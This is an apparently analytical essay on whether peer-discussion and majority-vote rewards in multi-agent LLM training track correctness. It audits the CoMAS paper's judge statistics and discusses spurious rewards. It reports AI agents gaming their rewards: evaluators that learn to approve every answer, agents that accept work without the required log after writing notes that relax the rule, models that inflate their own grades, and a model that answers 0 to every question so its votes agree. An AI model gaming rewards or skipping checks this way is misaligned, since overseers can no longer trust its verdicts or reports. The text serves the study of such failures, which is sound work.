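These figures mean little without the base rate, which is the policy's accuracy, or the share of its answers that are correct. A judge that accepts every answer has a precision equal to the base rate, so the drifted judge's 40% is no better here than accepting everything. The same 40% would be impressive on a question that the policy gets right 5% of the time. Precision also changes with question difficulty, even with the same judge. The lenient judge's precision would be 86% if the policy were right 80% of the time, and 14% if the policy were right 10% of the time.

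Precision exceeds the base rate by exactly the covariance divided by the pass rate, so precision and discrimination always match on whether a judge helps, though they can differ on how much. Precision matters most for filtering, where developers train only on the answers the judge accepts. Filtering corresponds to a tilt with a very large λ. If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions, its new accuracy equals the judge's precision.

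Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by T/F, which is 1.5 for the lenient judge and 10 for the harsh one. A judge that accepted 10% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones would multiply the ratio by 20, making it an even better filter. But its discrimination is only 0.095, so with small steps, training would be slower than with the lenient judge. It would also discard 90% of the correct answers, giving it a recall of 10%. In the more general analysis in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the benefit of filtering by a proxy, relative to filtering by true success, depends on how well the two correlate and how strongly each distinguishes between the available actions.

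The conflicting advice may partly reflect this difference between filtering and weighting. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved majority-vote training when its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote, but harmed training when it served as a strict filter.

### Easy questions, hard questions

So far we have considered answers to only one question, but an audit usually pools answers to many. In the pooled data, a reward can correlate strongly with correctness even if it never scores the better of two answers to the same question higher.

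*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhou) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. If a score of 1 counts as accepting an answer, the true-positive rate over all twenty answers is 90% and the false-positive rate is 10%, so discrimination, the difference between the two, is 0.8. Within each question discrimination is zero because every answer gets the same score, so the 0.8 reflects only the difference between the questions.

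A milder version of this pattern appeared in real models. The scores measured certainty, computed from the model's next-token probabilities, so this is evidence about a model's confidence and not about discussion rewards. Across five models and four measures, certainty always distinguished easy from hard questions better than it distinguished correct from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, how well it distinguished correct from wrong answers was close to chance.

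Confidence ratings can be well calibrated, meaning that they match actual accuracy overall, yet barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate their own answers, then used the ratings to weight votes. The best-calibrated method, a plain yes/no rating, was the least useful for voting. It rated the correct answer higher in 52.2% of pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and ordinary voting needed only slightly more answers to match its results. The most useful method, based on the probability that the model assigned to "yes", was less well calibrated but ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly.

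Per-problem normalisation, as in GRPO, removes differences between questions. In the two-question example, every answer's reward equals its group's average, so no learning takes place. Batch-wide normalisation, which CoMAS uses, keeps those differences. The rewards for the twenty answers have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so all ten answers to the easy question get an advantage of +1, including the wrong one, and all ten answers to the hard question get −1, including the correct one.

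This doesn't favour correct answers, though it may look like a stronger signal. Subtracting a constant from every reward, whether the group's average or the batch's, doesn't change the covariance within a question. Equal advantages cancel on average and leave only noise, as with the scorers' constant reward.

Under both methods, the average improvement per question therefore depends on discrimination within questions. The methods differ in how much weight they give each question. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the question's own rewards, which is 0.45 if the judge accepts 72% of the answers and 0.22 if it accepts 95%, so it amplifies the rewards about twice as much at 95%. Batch-wide normalisation divides all rewards by the same number.

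An audit can measure discrimination within questions by sampling several answers to the same prompt, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one, and calculating how often the correct answer gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. For a yes/no judge, this rate equals (1 + discrimination)/2, so 50% means the reward gives no information about which answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues weight questions equally, while Taubenfeld and colleagues weight pairs equally. Weighting pairs equally is better for forecasting training, because the number of pairs from a question is proportional to a(1 − a), the factor in the covariance.

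### What to plot during training

Plotting the average reward, task accuracy, false-positive rate and discrimination within questions during training can reveal most of what can go wrong. If reward and accuracy rise together while discrimination stays steady, training is probably working. If reward and the false-positive rate rise while accuracy stays flat, the judge is accepting more wrong answers. At least in CoMAS, a flat reward doesn't necessarily mean failure, because evaluators may learn to find more faults as solvers improve, and the solver's reward could then stay the same or fall.

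Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting a ground-truth reward alongside the training reward. More frequent measurements would be better, because in one majority-vote run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

Errors in the ground-truth check can distort every curve except the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that simple matching rules reject many valid answers, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Suppose a checker recognises half of the 40 correct answers in the example above. The measured accuracy drops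 to 20%, and the harsh judge's false-positive rate appears to be 16% instead of 5%. The judge's gap changes from −17 points to +3, so a judge that understates accuracy seems to overstate it. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers the judge accepted and the checker rejected.

The false-positive rate can rise because the answers changed or because the judge did. To tell which, developers can keep a frozen copy of the judge from the start of training and have it grade the current answers. Zhou did this and found that the frozen judge also accepted more wrong answers after training, so the answers must have changed. In CoMAS, the frozen copy has to include the evaluators as well as the scorers, because new criticism could change the score even if the scorer stayed the same.

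Having the current judge mark the old answers also helps. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 60% to 90%. If the frozen judge accepts 85% of the new wrong answers and the current judge accepts 65% of the old ones, the new answers account for 25 points of the rise and the new judge for 5. The comparison should use questions that the policy got wrong both times. Otherwise the rate might rise only because the policy has stopped making its more obvious mistakes.

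The two effects may not add up to the whole rise. For example, the current judge might accept 90% of the new wrong answers, while the frozen judge accepts only 62% of them and the current judge accepts only 63% of the old ones. Most of the rise would then come from the combination of the two changes, because the judge would have become lenient towards the kind of wrong answer that the policy has learned to give.

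## Did the CoMAS reward pick out correct answers?

The CoMAS reward favored correct answers, but only slightly. Xue and colleagues compared the reward with a verifier's verdicts at seven points in training. Solutions the agents accepted were correct more often than solutions in general, by about one percentage point before training and three to five points afterwards. They draw the stronger conclusion that the model improved because the reward became more accurate, and that reward hacking played no part.

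### The audit

Xue and colleagues audited the rewards by converting each one into a yes/no verdict and comparing it with ground truth. They report precision and recall (the true-positive rate) alongside the model's accuracy on a validation set. If each training step uses 64 of the 2,000 tasks, as the published settings suggest, the run lasts about 31 steps and the last check comes almost at the end.

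The accuracy, precision and recall below are the published figures. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that validation accuracy equals the share of scored solutions that were correct, which Xue and colleagues do not confirm.

| Step | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Precision minus accuracy (points) | Pass rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
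| 0 | 38.38 | 39.52 | 20.29 | 1.14 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 40.98 | 45.16 | 33.36 | 4.18 | 30.3 | 28.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 42.05 | 46.31 | 38.11 | 4.26 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 40.90 | 45.30 | 37.65 | 4.40 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 43.30 | 46.68 | 34.97 | 3.38 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 43.92 | 48.57 | 33.20 | 4.65 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 45.75 | 50.10 | 28.95 | 4.35 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 0.05 |

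At step 30, accuracy was 45.75%, so 4,575 of every 10,000 scored solutions were correct. Recall was 28.95%, so the agents accepted about 1,324 of those. Since 50.10% of all accepted solutions were correct, the agents accepted about 2,640 in total, including about 1,320 of the 5,425 wrong solutions, or 24.3%. Discrimination is therefore 0.2895 − 0.243, or about 0.046.

A score of 0.05 means the signal favors correct answers, but only very weakly. A judge that tossed a coin would score zero, and the lenient judge in the earlier example scored 0.30. A perfect judge would fall to 0.05 if 47.5% of its verdicts were reversed at random. It would then give a correct solution a better verdict than a wrong one in about 52% of pairs, counting ties as half.

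### How firm is the estimate?

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of scored solutions that were correct. At step 30, discrimination would be about 0.10 if the base rate were 40% and close to zero if it were 50%. The scored solutions may come from the training discussions. The tasks there are harder than average, which would lower the base rate, but solvers can also read earlier criticism, which would raise it.

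Xue and colleagues also don't say whether a score of 2 counts as acceptance. Reducing three scores to two verdicts loses information, so the reward used in training may have been somewhat more informative than these figures indicate.

The audit also appears to pool answers to different questions, so some of the 0.05 may come from scorers accepting more answers to easy questions. Scorers may be even worse at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and that ability determines whether training improves accuracy. The sample size is missing too. With 2,000 scored solutions, the standard error of the precision at step 30 would be about 2 points, and with 500 it would be more than 4. A positive margin at all seven checks makes luck a less likely explanation, although the checks are not independent if they reuse the same questions.

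### Is this evidence against reward hacking?

Recall peaked at step 10 and then fell at every check, losing 9 points while accuracy gained almost 4. By step 30, the agents were rejecting 71% of correct solutions. Xue and colleagues write that precision and recall both increase alongside accuracy, which is true if one compares only the beginning and the end.

Precision would have risen with accuracy even if the scorers had learned nothing, because a better solver produces a larger share of correct answers. Between steps 5 and 30, precision rose by 4.94 points and accuracy by 4.77. The margin between them grew appreciably only during the first five steps.

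Still, the figures are evidence against the simplest kind of reward hacking, in which scorers accept more and more wrong answers. The pass rate was always below accuracy, with a judge–truth gap of about −19 points at the start, −7 at step 10 and −19 again at the end, so solvers were not getting inflated scores at this threshold.

However, evaluators can gain reward by getting correct solutions rejected. After step 10, the agents accepted fewer correct solutions (down 9 points) and fewer wrong ones (down 8 points). This could be because evaluators learned to write objections that succeed whether or not the solution is right, or because the scorers became stricter. Rescoring the later discussions with a frozen copy of the original scorers could help separate these explanations, but Xue and colleagues report no such test.

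It is also unclear how a reward this weak could produce the whole rise in accuracy. Only about 45% of the solutions that the agents accepted at step 5 were correct. If training only shifted the policy towards solutions of that kind, its accuracy would reach at most about 45%, and only once it produced nothing else. But accuracy reached 45.75% while the agents were still rejecting about three quarters of the solutions.

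Something else must have contributed to the improvement. Perhaps the evaluators and scorers set a higher standard as they changed, or practice at finding errors made the agents better at solving problems. Part of the improvement may also have had little to do with whether the rewards were right.

### The flat reward curve

Xue and colleagues also plot each agent's average normalised reward, which fluctuates in the middle of training but stays near 0.5. In their conference slides, they take this to mean that training is stable and balanced.

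"Normalised" could refer to two steps in CoMAS. The first converts scores of 1 to 3 into rewards between 0 and 1, and the second subtracts the batch average before the weight update. The second step makes the average reward zero, so a curve near 0.5 must show the rewards before that step.

Xue and colleagues don't specify which roles the average includes. Scorers earn 0 for a readable score, so including them equally would lower the average to about 0.33. The curve therefore probably covers only solvers and evaluators, whose rewards always average 0.5 across the team, whether the scorers are perfect or random.

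An individual agent's average reward can change, because one agent may win more exchanges than the others. The curves converge, which suggests that the four agents ended up evenly matched, though all four could still be poor at chemistry.

If the curve covered only solvers, it would show that the scorers gave an average score of about 2, but not whether they gave the higher scores to the correct solutions.

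Xue and colleagues contrast this stability with two altered versions of the method, in which the average reward started near 0.8 and then fell in one version and rose towards 1 in the other. But if the main curve includes both roles, the comparison is uneven, because rewards in the full method add up to a constant and those in the altered versions don't have to. The agents in the full method could have changed just as much without affecting the team's average. The pass rate in the audit did change, rising from 20% to 35% and then falling to 26%.

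### What improved on the benchmarks

Seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge give stronger evidence of improvement, because their results depend on answer keys and unit tests rather than on the agents' opinions of one another.

Xue and colleagues tested the trained agents in four settings. In direct use, a model answers once. In voting, it answers several times and the most common answer is used. In the other two, several agents work together, either through AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, or in a structured debate. The table gives gains over the untrained model in percentage points, with averages over the seven benchmarks.

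| Setting | Four 3B agents, range | Four 3B agents, average | One 3B agent, average | 7B version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 0.67 to 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.48 |
| Voting | 0.80 to 3.66 | 2.02 | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| AutoGen | 2.61 to 19.80 | 9.84 | 7.90 | 1.56 |
| Debate | 0.40 to 6.10 | 1.75 | −0.16 | 0.78 |

The four-agent version improved on every benchmark in every setting. The 7B version, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved in 27 of the 28 comparisons and showed no change in the other. That consistency is impressive, though most of the gains are small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gain of 1.83 points in direct use means three more problems solved.

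Xue and colleagues repeated the direct-use tests with five random seeds. The average gain was slightly larger, at 2.03 points, with gains on individual benchmarks ranging from 1.00 on the GSM8K word problems to 4.39 on HumanEval. This makes it unlikely that the gains come from luck in sampling the answers. But the seeds varied only the evaluation, and Xue and colleagues don't report a second training run, which might produce a different model.

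The largest gain, 19.80 points, was on GSM8K in the AutoGen setting, where the untrained model solved only 52.60% of the problems, compared with 84.00% when asked directly. Training raised the AutoGen score to 72.40%, still well below the untrained model's direct score.

So most of this gain probably comes from handling the AutoGen conversation better rather than from better mathematics. The 7B results support this. The untrained 7B model scored only 1 point lower in AutoGen than when used directly, and training added 2.60 points on the same problems.

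The gain also does not require several agents. A single-agent version that wrote, criticised and scored its own solutions gained 20.80 points on GSM8K through AutoGen, more than the four-agent version.

Outside AutoGen, the number of agents seems to matter more. The single agent barely improved in direct use and got slightly worse in voting and debate, while four agents improved in all three. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction between agents is critical. But the four agents also had far more training. Xue and colleagues count 48,000 interaction samples generated in training with one agent and 768,000 with four, or four times as many per agent. A fair test would give the single agent the same amount of training.

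### Would a random reward have worked too?

Better benchmark results show that the model improved, but not that it improved because the reward was right. The random-reward experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tried several uninformative or misleading rewards in place of ground truth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points when the model was rewarded only for matching a wrong answer, by 21.4 points with random rewards, and by 13.8 points when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

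Part of the explanation is that this model improved by doing more of what already worked for it. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually pushed the share with code above 90%.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because training limits how far a token's probability may move. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 10% gets no further upward push once it passes 12%, while a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards would otherwise cancel, so the limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gain disappeared, and separate runs improved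 or got worse by chance.

Two other papers give somewhat different accounts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training on random rewards with this limit mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs, or how widely it spreads its choices. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes gains in Qwen2.5 models to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. On any of these accounts, accuracy can rise even if the reward contains no information about which answers are correct.

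It is uncertain how much of this applies to CoMAS. CoMAS has the same 20% limit, which takes effect only if the program updates the weights more than once on the same outputs. It probably does, because 64 tasks produce 1,536 outputs, or about 384 per agent, and the listed training batch size is 64. But Shao and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In their experiments, smaller models benefited less from random rewards, and models already trained with reinforcement learning gained little from almost any reward. A 20-point gain from random rewards therefore seems unlikely here, but one or two points would be enough to account for most of the direct-use results.

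A weak reward can also help because a small amount of correct information may be enough for a Qwen model to improve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with very little data or with faulty rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 after training on eight mathematics questions with correct rewards. Under weak supervision, Qwen models did well in mathematics and science, while Llama models often failed to generalise. Rahman and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' success to earlier training in those subjects. CoMAS mostly trained Qwen models, largely on mathematics and science, so its results may be weak evidence of how the same reward would work with other models or subjects.

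Xue and colleagues report no random-reward control. Some of their comparisons come close to one, and they point in different directions.

The CoMAS paper's version of majority-vote training used dummy rewards for programming and science tasks. Over the five evaluation seeds, it still gained 3.80 points on the MBPP programming benchmark, twice as much as CoMAS, and 1.77 points on the SciBench science benchmark, slightly more than CoMAS. It did worse than CoMAS on HumanEval and GPQA. Its mathematics rewards came from real votes, and learning from them may have carried over to other subjects. Even so, a model can evidently improve at programming without an informative reward for programming.

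MAPoRL's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that reward accuracy drove the gains. MAPoRL trained on a verifier's verdicts, yet its average gain in direct use was 1.27 points, compared with 2.03 for CoMAS. If reward accuracy were the main cause, training with a verifier should have produced much larger gains than training with a judge whose discrimination was 0.05. The methods also organise discussions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

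However, not every reward helps the model. In direct use, the two altered versions of CoMAS made it slightly worse on average, by 0.78 points without the evaluation step and 0.04 points without the scoring step. Xue and colleagues compare these results with the full method's gain of 1.50 points with four agents, although they describe their ablations as using two. With two agents, the full method gained only 0.32 points. If the altered versions did use two agents, that is the fairer comparison, and the full reward's advantage is much smaller.

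A direct control would shuffle the scores among the solutions before computing the rewards and keep everything else in CoMAS the same. The agents would get the same mixture of high and low rewards, but the rewards would be unrelated to quality. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses two related controls: a reward decided by a coin toss and an inverted reward given only for wrong answers. In the summary of the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend such baselines as a standard check, along with tests on several model families.

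No replication of CoMAS or second audit of its reward appears to have been published as of October 2026. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, an August 2026 survey, mentions CoMAS alongside MAPoRL as a way of turning discussion into rewards, but doesn't discuss whether those rewards track correctness. Xue and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could repeat the audit with a known base rate and run the shuffled-score control.

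## How can agents earn more by agreeing with one another?

When a reward depends on whether agents' verdicts match, agents can earn it by approving every answer, which takes less work than finding out whether each one is correct. This happened in one of the two altered versions of CoMAS that Xue and colleagues built to find out which steps the method needs.

### Two altered versions of CoMAS

In one version, Xue and colleagues removed the scorer. Evaluators read each solution and judged it correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of evaluators who judged its solution correct, and the evaluators earned a reward for agreeing with one another. The average reward started at about 0.8 and rose steadily towards 1.0 as the agents learned to approve every solution.

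A discussion from this version shows how little the approval can mean. The task was to calculate the Hall voltage, a small voltage that appears across a current-carrying strip in a magnetic field. The copper strip is 150 micrometres thick and carries 34 amperes in a field of 0.95 tesla. The voltage equals the current times the field, divided by the product of the thickness and the density of mobile charge, or about 16 millionths of a volt.

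The solver answered 0.95 volts, roughly 60,000 times too high. It invented a formula that omits the current and the thickness, and in which everything except the field strength cancels. The first evaluator repeated the steps and approved them. The second said there was a calculation error, repeated the calculation, got the same result, and approved it too. Under this version's rules, all three earn the full reward.

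In the other version, Xue and colleagues removed the evaluator, so an agent scored each solution without reading any criticism. The average reward again started near 0.8 but then fell. Xue and colleagues describe the fall as unexpected and attribute it to judges becoming stricter.

One example is a chemistry problem about how much hydrogen forms when equal amounts of carbon monoxide and steam react. The correct answer is 0.325 moles. The solver used the right method and got 0.323, less than 1% off. The scorer gave the solution a 1, the lowest score. It marked the solution down for an approximation that doesn't appear in it, and for not using the container's volume, which cancels out of the equation.

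The two failures probably have different causes. Agents can earn more reward by approving everything when there is no scorer. In the version without an evaluator, it isn't clear that being strict earns any agent more. If scorers in that version still earn the same reward for any readable score, the reward doesn't keep their standards steady, and they can become stricter or more lenient.

The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points, for direct use and for voting.

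| Benchmark | No evaluation, direct | No evaluation, voting | No scoring, direct | No scoring, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| MATH-500 | −0.80 | −1.40 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| HumanEval | −5.49 | −2.44 | 0.00 | −1.83 |
| MBPP | +1.00 | −0.60 | +1.40 | +0.20 |
| SciBench | +0.20 | +0.40 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | +0.22 | −0.45 | +1.34 | +1.12 |
| MMLU | +0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
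| Average | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.04 | −0.27 |

All four average changes are negative, but 10 of the 28 individual results rose. On GPQA, the version without scoring beat the full method in both settings. In direct use, the average loss without evaluation comes entirely from HumanEval, where the model solved nine fewer of the 164 problems, because the changes on the other six benchmarks cancel out.

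The losses without scoring are too small to mean much. The five-seed tests of the untrained model suggest that random variation in sampling the answers moves a seven-benchmark average by about 0.3 points. So the agents learned to approve everything without becoming clearly worse at solving problems, but also without the gains of the full method.

The damage may have stayed small because the weights stop changing once every evaluator approves. Every output then earns 1, so every advantage is zero. When approval is nearly universal, however, the algorithm penalises disagreement severely. Suppose 98 of 100 evaluations are approvals that earn 1, and the remaining two earn 0 because one evaluator approved and the other rejected. If the algorithm normalises these 100 rewards together, each of the two gets an advantage of −7, and each of the others gets +0.14. The 98 rewarded approvals total about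 +14, which outweighs the −7 for the other approval, but nothing offsets the −7 for the single rejection.

### The agreement game

Xue and colleagues don't give a formula for the consistency reward. In the simplest version, two evaluators judge a solution separately, and each earns 1 if their verdicts match and 0 otherwise. The table shows one evaluator's reward.

| | Partner approves | Partner rejects |
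|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two evaluators who always approve are in equilibrium, because each earns 1 by approving and 0 by rejecting. They are also in equilibrium if both always reject. However, the solver's reward favours approval, because training leads the solver to produce more of the kinds of solution that evaluators approve.

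Honest judging can also be an equilibrium, but it earns less reward. Suppose 40% of solutions are correct, and an honest evaluator approves 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If the evaluators' errors are independent, two honest evaluators are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their verdicts match 68% of the time. An honest evaluator approves 44% of all solutions, so a partner that approves everything would match it only 44% of the time.

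| | Partner judges honestly | Partner approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Approve everything | 0.44 | 1 |

An evaluator earns more by judging honestly if its partner does too. But if more than 30% of the time the partner approves without looking, and otherwise judges honestly, the evaluator earns more by approving everything. Two evaluators that both approve everything without looking earn 1 each, and neither can earn more by looking again.

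If evaluators are bad at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose they approve 50% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.05, which is about what the CoMAS audit implied. An honest evaluator then agrees with an honest partner 50.3% of the time, while an evaluator that rejects everything agrees with that partner 53% of the time.

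Training doesn't search for equilibria, but it can still end up in one. Let x be the probability that an evaluator approves, whatever the solution. If its partner behaves the same way, approving earns x on average and rejecting earns 1 − x. A small step of gradient training then changes the log-odds of approval, ln(x/(1 − x)), in proportion to

x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

This is positive if x is above one half and negative if it is below, so the more common verdict becomes even more common. An average reward of 0.8 at the start suggests that the CoMAS evaluators already approved most solutions, in which case this effect pushes them towards approving all of them.

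The full version of CoMAS removes this incentive. Its solver and evaluator split a fixed total reward, so they can't both gain from an approval. The audit is consistent with this, since the scorers never accepted more than about 35% of the solutions. But splitting the reward doesn't make the scorer's verdict more accurate.

### When accepting without checking pays

Agents may stop checking each other's work even when they are rewarded for matching the truth rather than for agreeing with one another. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game that two agents play for ten episodes. In every episode, each agent solves its own task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. It may accept only if it has received the complete log of how the other agent did the work.

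The logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives. The only verdict that follows the rule is to reject. After each episode, however, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the facts, and a matching verdict earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, then on average

- accepting without the log earns 10p
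- rejecting earns 10(1 − p)

Accepting therefore earns more reward whenever p is above one half. In these tasks p was about 0.87, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told that it had been wrong.

A penalty for accepting bad work might seem to solve this. Let a verdict earn +1 if it matches the facts and −1 if it doesn't, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues show that accepting blindly still pays if

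p > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ)

At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 to prevent this, and the required penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. So checking is hardest to sustain when the agents are good at their work. Luo and colleagues respond by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict instead of the outcome.

In an earlier study of the same game by Shi and colleagues, language-model agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Luo and colleagues examined the private notes that agents wrote between episodes and found that 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that were still rejecting work accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. A language model decided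 which notes relaxed the rule, so these numbers depend on its judgment too.

This evidence comes from a related situation that differs from discussion rewards in three ways. The feedback comes from ground truth, and the agents learn from their memories of earlier episodes while their weights stay fixed. The agents also never received the log they needed, whereas a CoMAS scorer is given the whole solution.

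The payoff condition extends to agents that can check but make mistakes. Suppose an agent's checks give the right verdict 80% of the time, for correct and wrong work alike. If the agent is rewarded for matching the truth, it earns an average of 0.8 per verdict by checking and p, the probability that the other agent is right, by accepting everything. Accepting everything therefore earns more than checking when the other agent is right more than 80% of the time.

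A reward for correct verdicts can push a weak judge from rejecting every solution to accepting every solution just because training has improved the solutions. If the policy is right 40% of the time, a judge that doesn't check its solutions will be correct more often by rejecting them all. If training raises that to 60%, the same judge does better by accepting them all. Its verdicts are useless in both cases because they don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

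### Grading one's own work

The simplest way to make a judge and a solver agree is to use the same model for both. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models answer a question and then grade their own answer from 0 to 1. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward.

They argue that a model earns more by always giving itself the maximum reward. Suppose that maximum is 1, while honest grading earns at most 0.8 on average. Each honest step then earns at least 0.2 less on average. Later rewards can't make up the difference, because a model that always gives itself a 1 already receives the maximum at every later step.

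To test this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from ground truth and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward still came from ground truth. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of using the self-grade as the reward.

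The effect depended on the task. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with ground-truth rewards. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries, but only by about 0.20 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On single-digit arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task while giving itself inflated grades.

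For the summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the words of a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so even a fair self-grade can look inflated. That may partly explain why the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the self-grade had no effect on the reward. Including the self-grade in the reward added about 0.37 more.

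CoMAS agents also sometimes score their own solutions, but they have less incentive to inflate the scores. When the self-grade was the reward, training reinforced both the answer and the words that gave the grade. A CoMAS scorer gets no extra reward for giving a high score, so training never directly reinforces generous scoring, though it may do so indirectly through the shared weights.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which two models grade each other and each also earns a reward for its own grades. In the comments on *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, an online summary of the study, a reader asked whether two models grading each other would inflate their grades. The summary's author predicted that they would, because the signal would return to each model through the other, but thought harder tasks would be needed to show it.

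### What happens to majority votes

Majority-vote rewards also increase with agreement, and researchers have trained with them for much longer than with discussion rewards. The agreement is between samples from one policy rather than agents in a discussion, so results from majority-vote training are only indirect evidence about CoMAS.

Rahman and colleagues trained several small models on 1,024 problems this way. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single answer. At step 846, it answered 0 to unrelated questions and earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

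In one of those answers, the model correctly calculated how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water (68.4 grams), then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, and again answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, but the reward depended only on the final answer, and its samples could always agree on 0.

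The exact timing of the collapse is uncertain. An appendix attributes the collapse to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instead, and lists 496 updates per run, fewer than 846.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training in mathematics, improved under majority voting, on both mathematics and science. The extra training may help because more of the initial majorities are correct, or because the model is more certain of its answers from the start. Rahman and colleagues restored learning in a failing model by first training it on worked reasoning.

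In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with an answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark scores fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

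They explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes an already common answer more common. Each full update is a tilt of the kind described earlier, which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, three full updates would raise an answer from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong.

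Experiments on single problems fit this account, although the reward there was the model's confidence in its whole answer rather than a vote. He et al. trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. On 22 of them, it became more certain of its initial answer. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening explains why a model becomes more certain of each answer. But 0 can't have been the most common initial answer to every science question, so something else must have led the model to repeat it across questions.

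### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that He and colleagues found training stayed stable with at most 128 problems, while datasets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. If training only sharpened the model towards its own majority answer on each problem, adding more problems shouldn't make such a difference.

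Ding explains it with a simplified model of training. Every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability that the policy answers +, and z the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the policy samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority, the average push on z is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the same expression as in the agreement game. Rewarding a sample for matching other samples, or an evaluator for matching a partner, makes the more common response even more common.

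In a neural network, problems also share parameters. Ding represents this by splitting the log-odds of problem i into two parts:

z_i = u_i + λv

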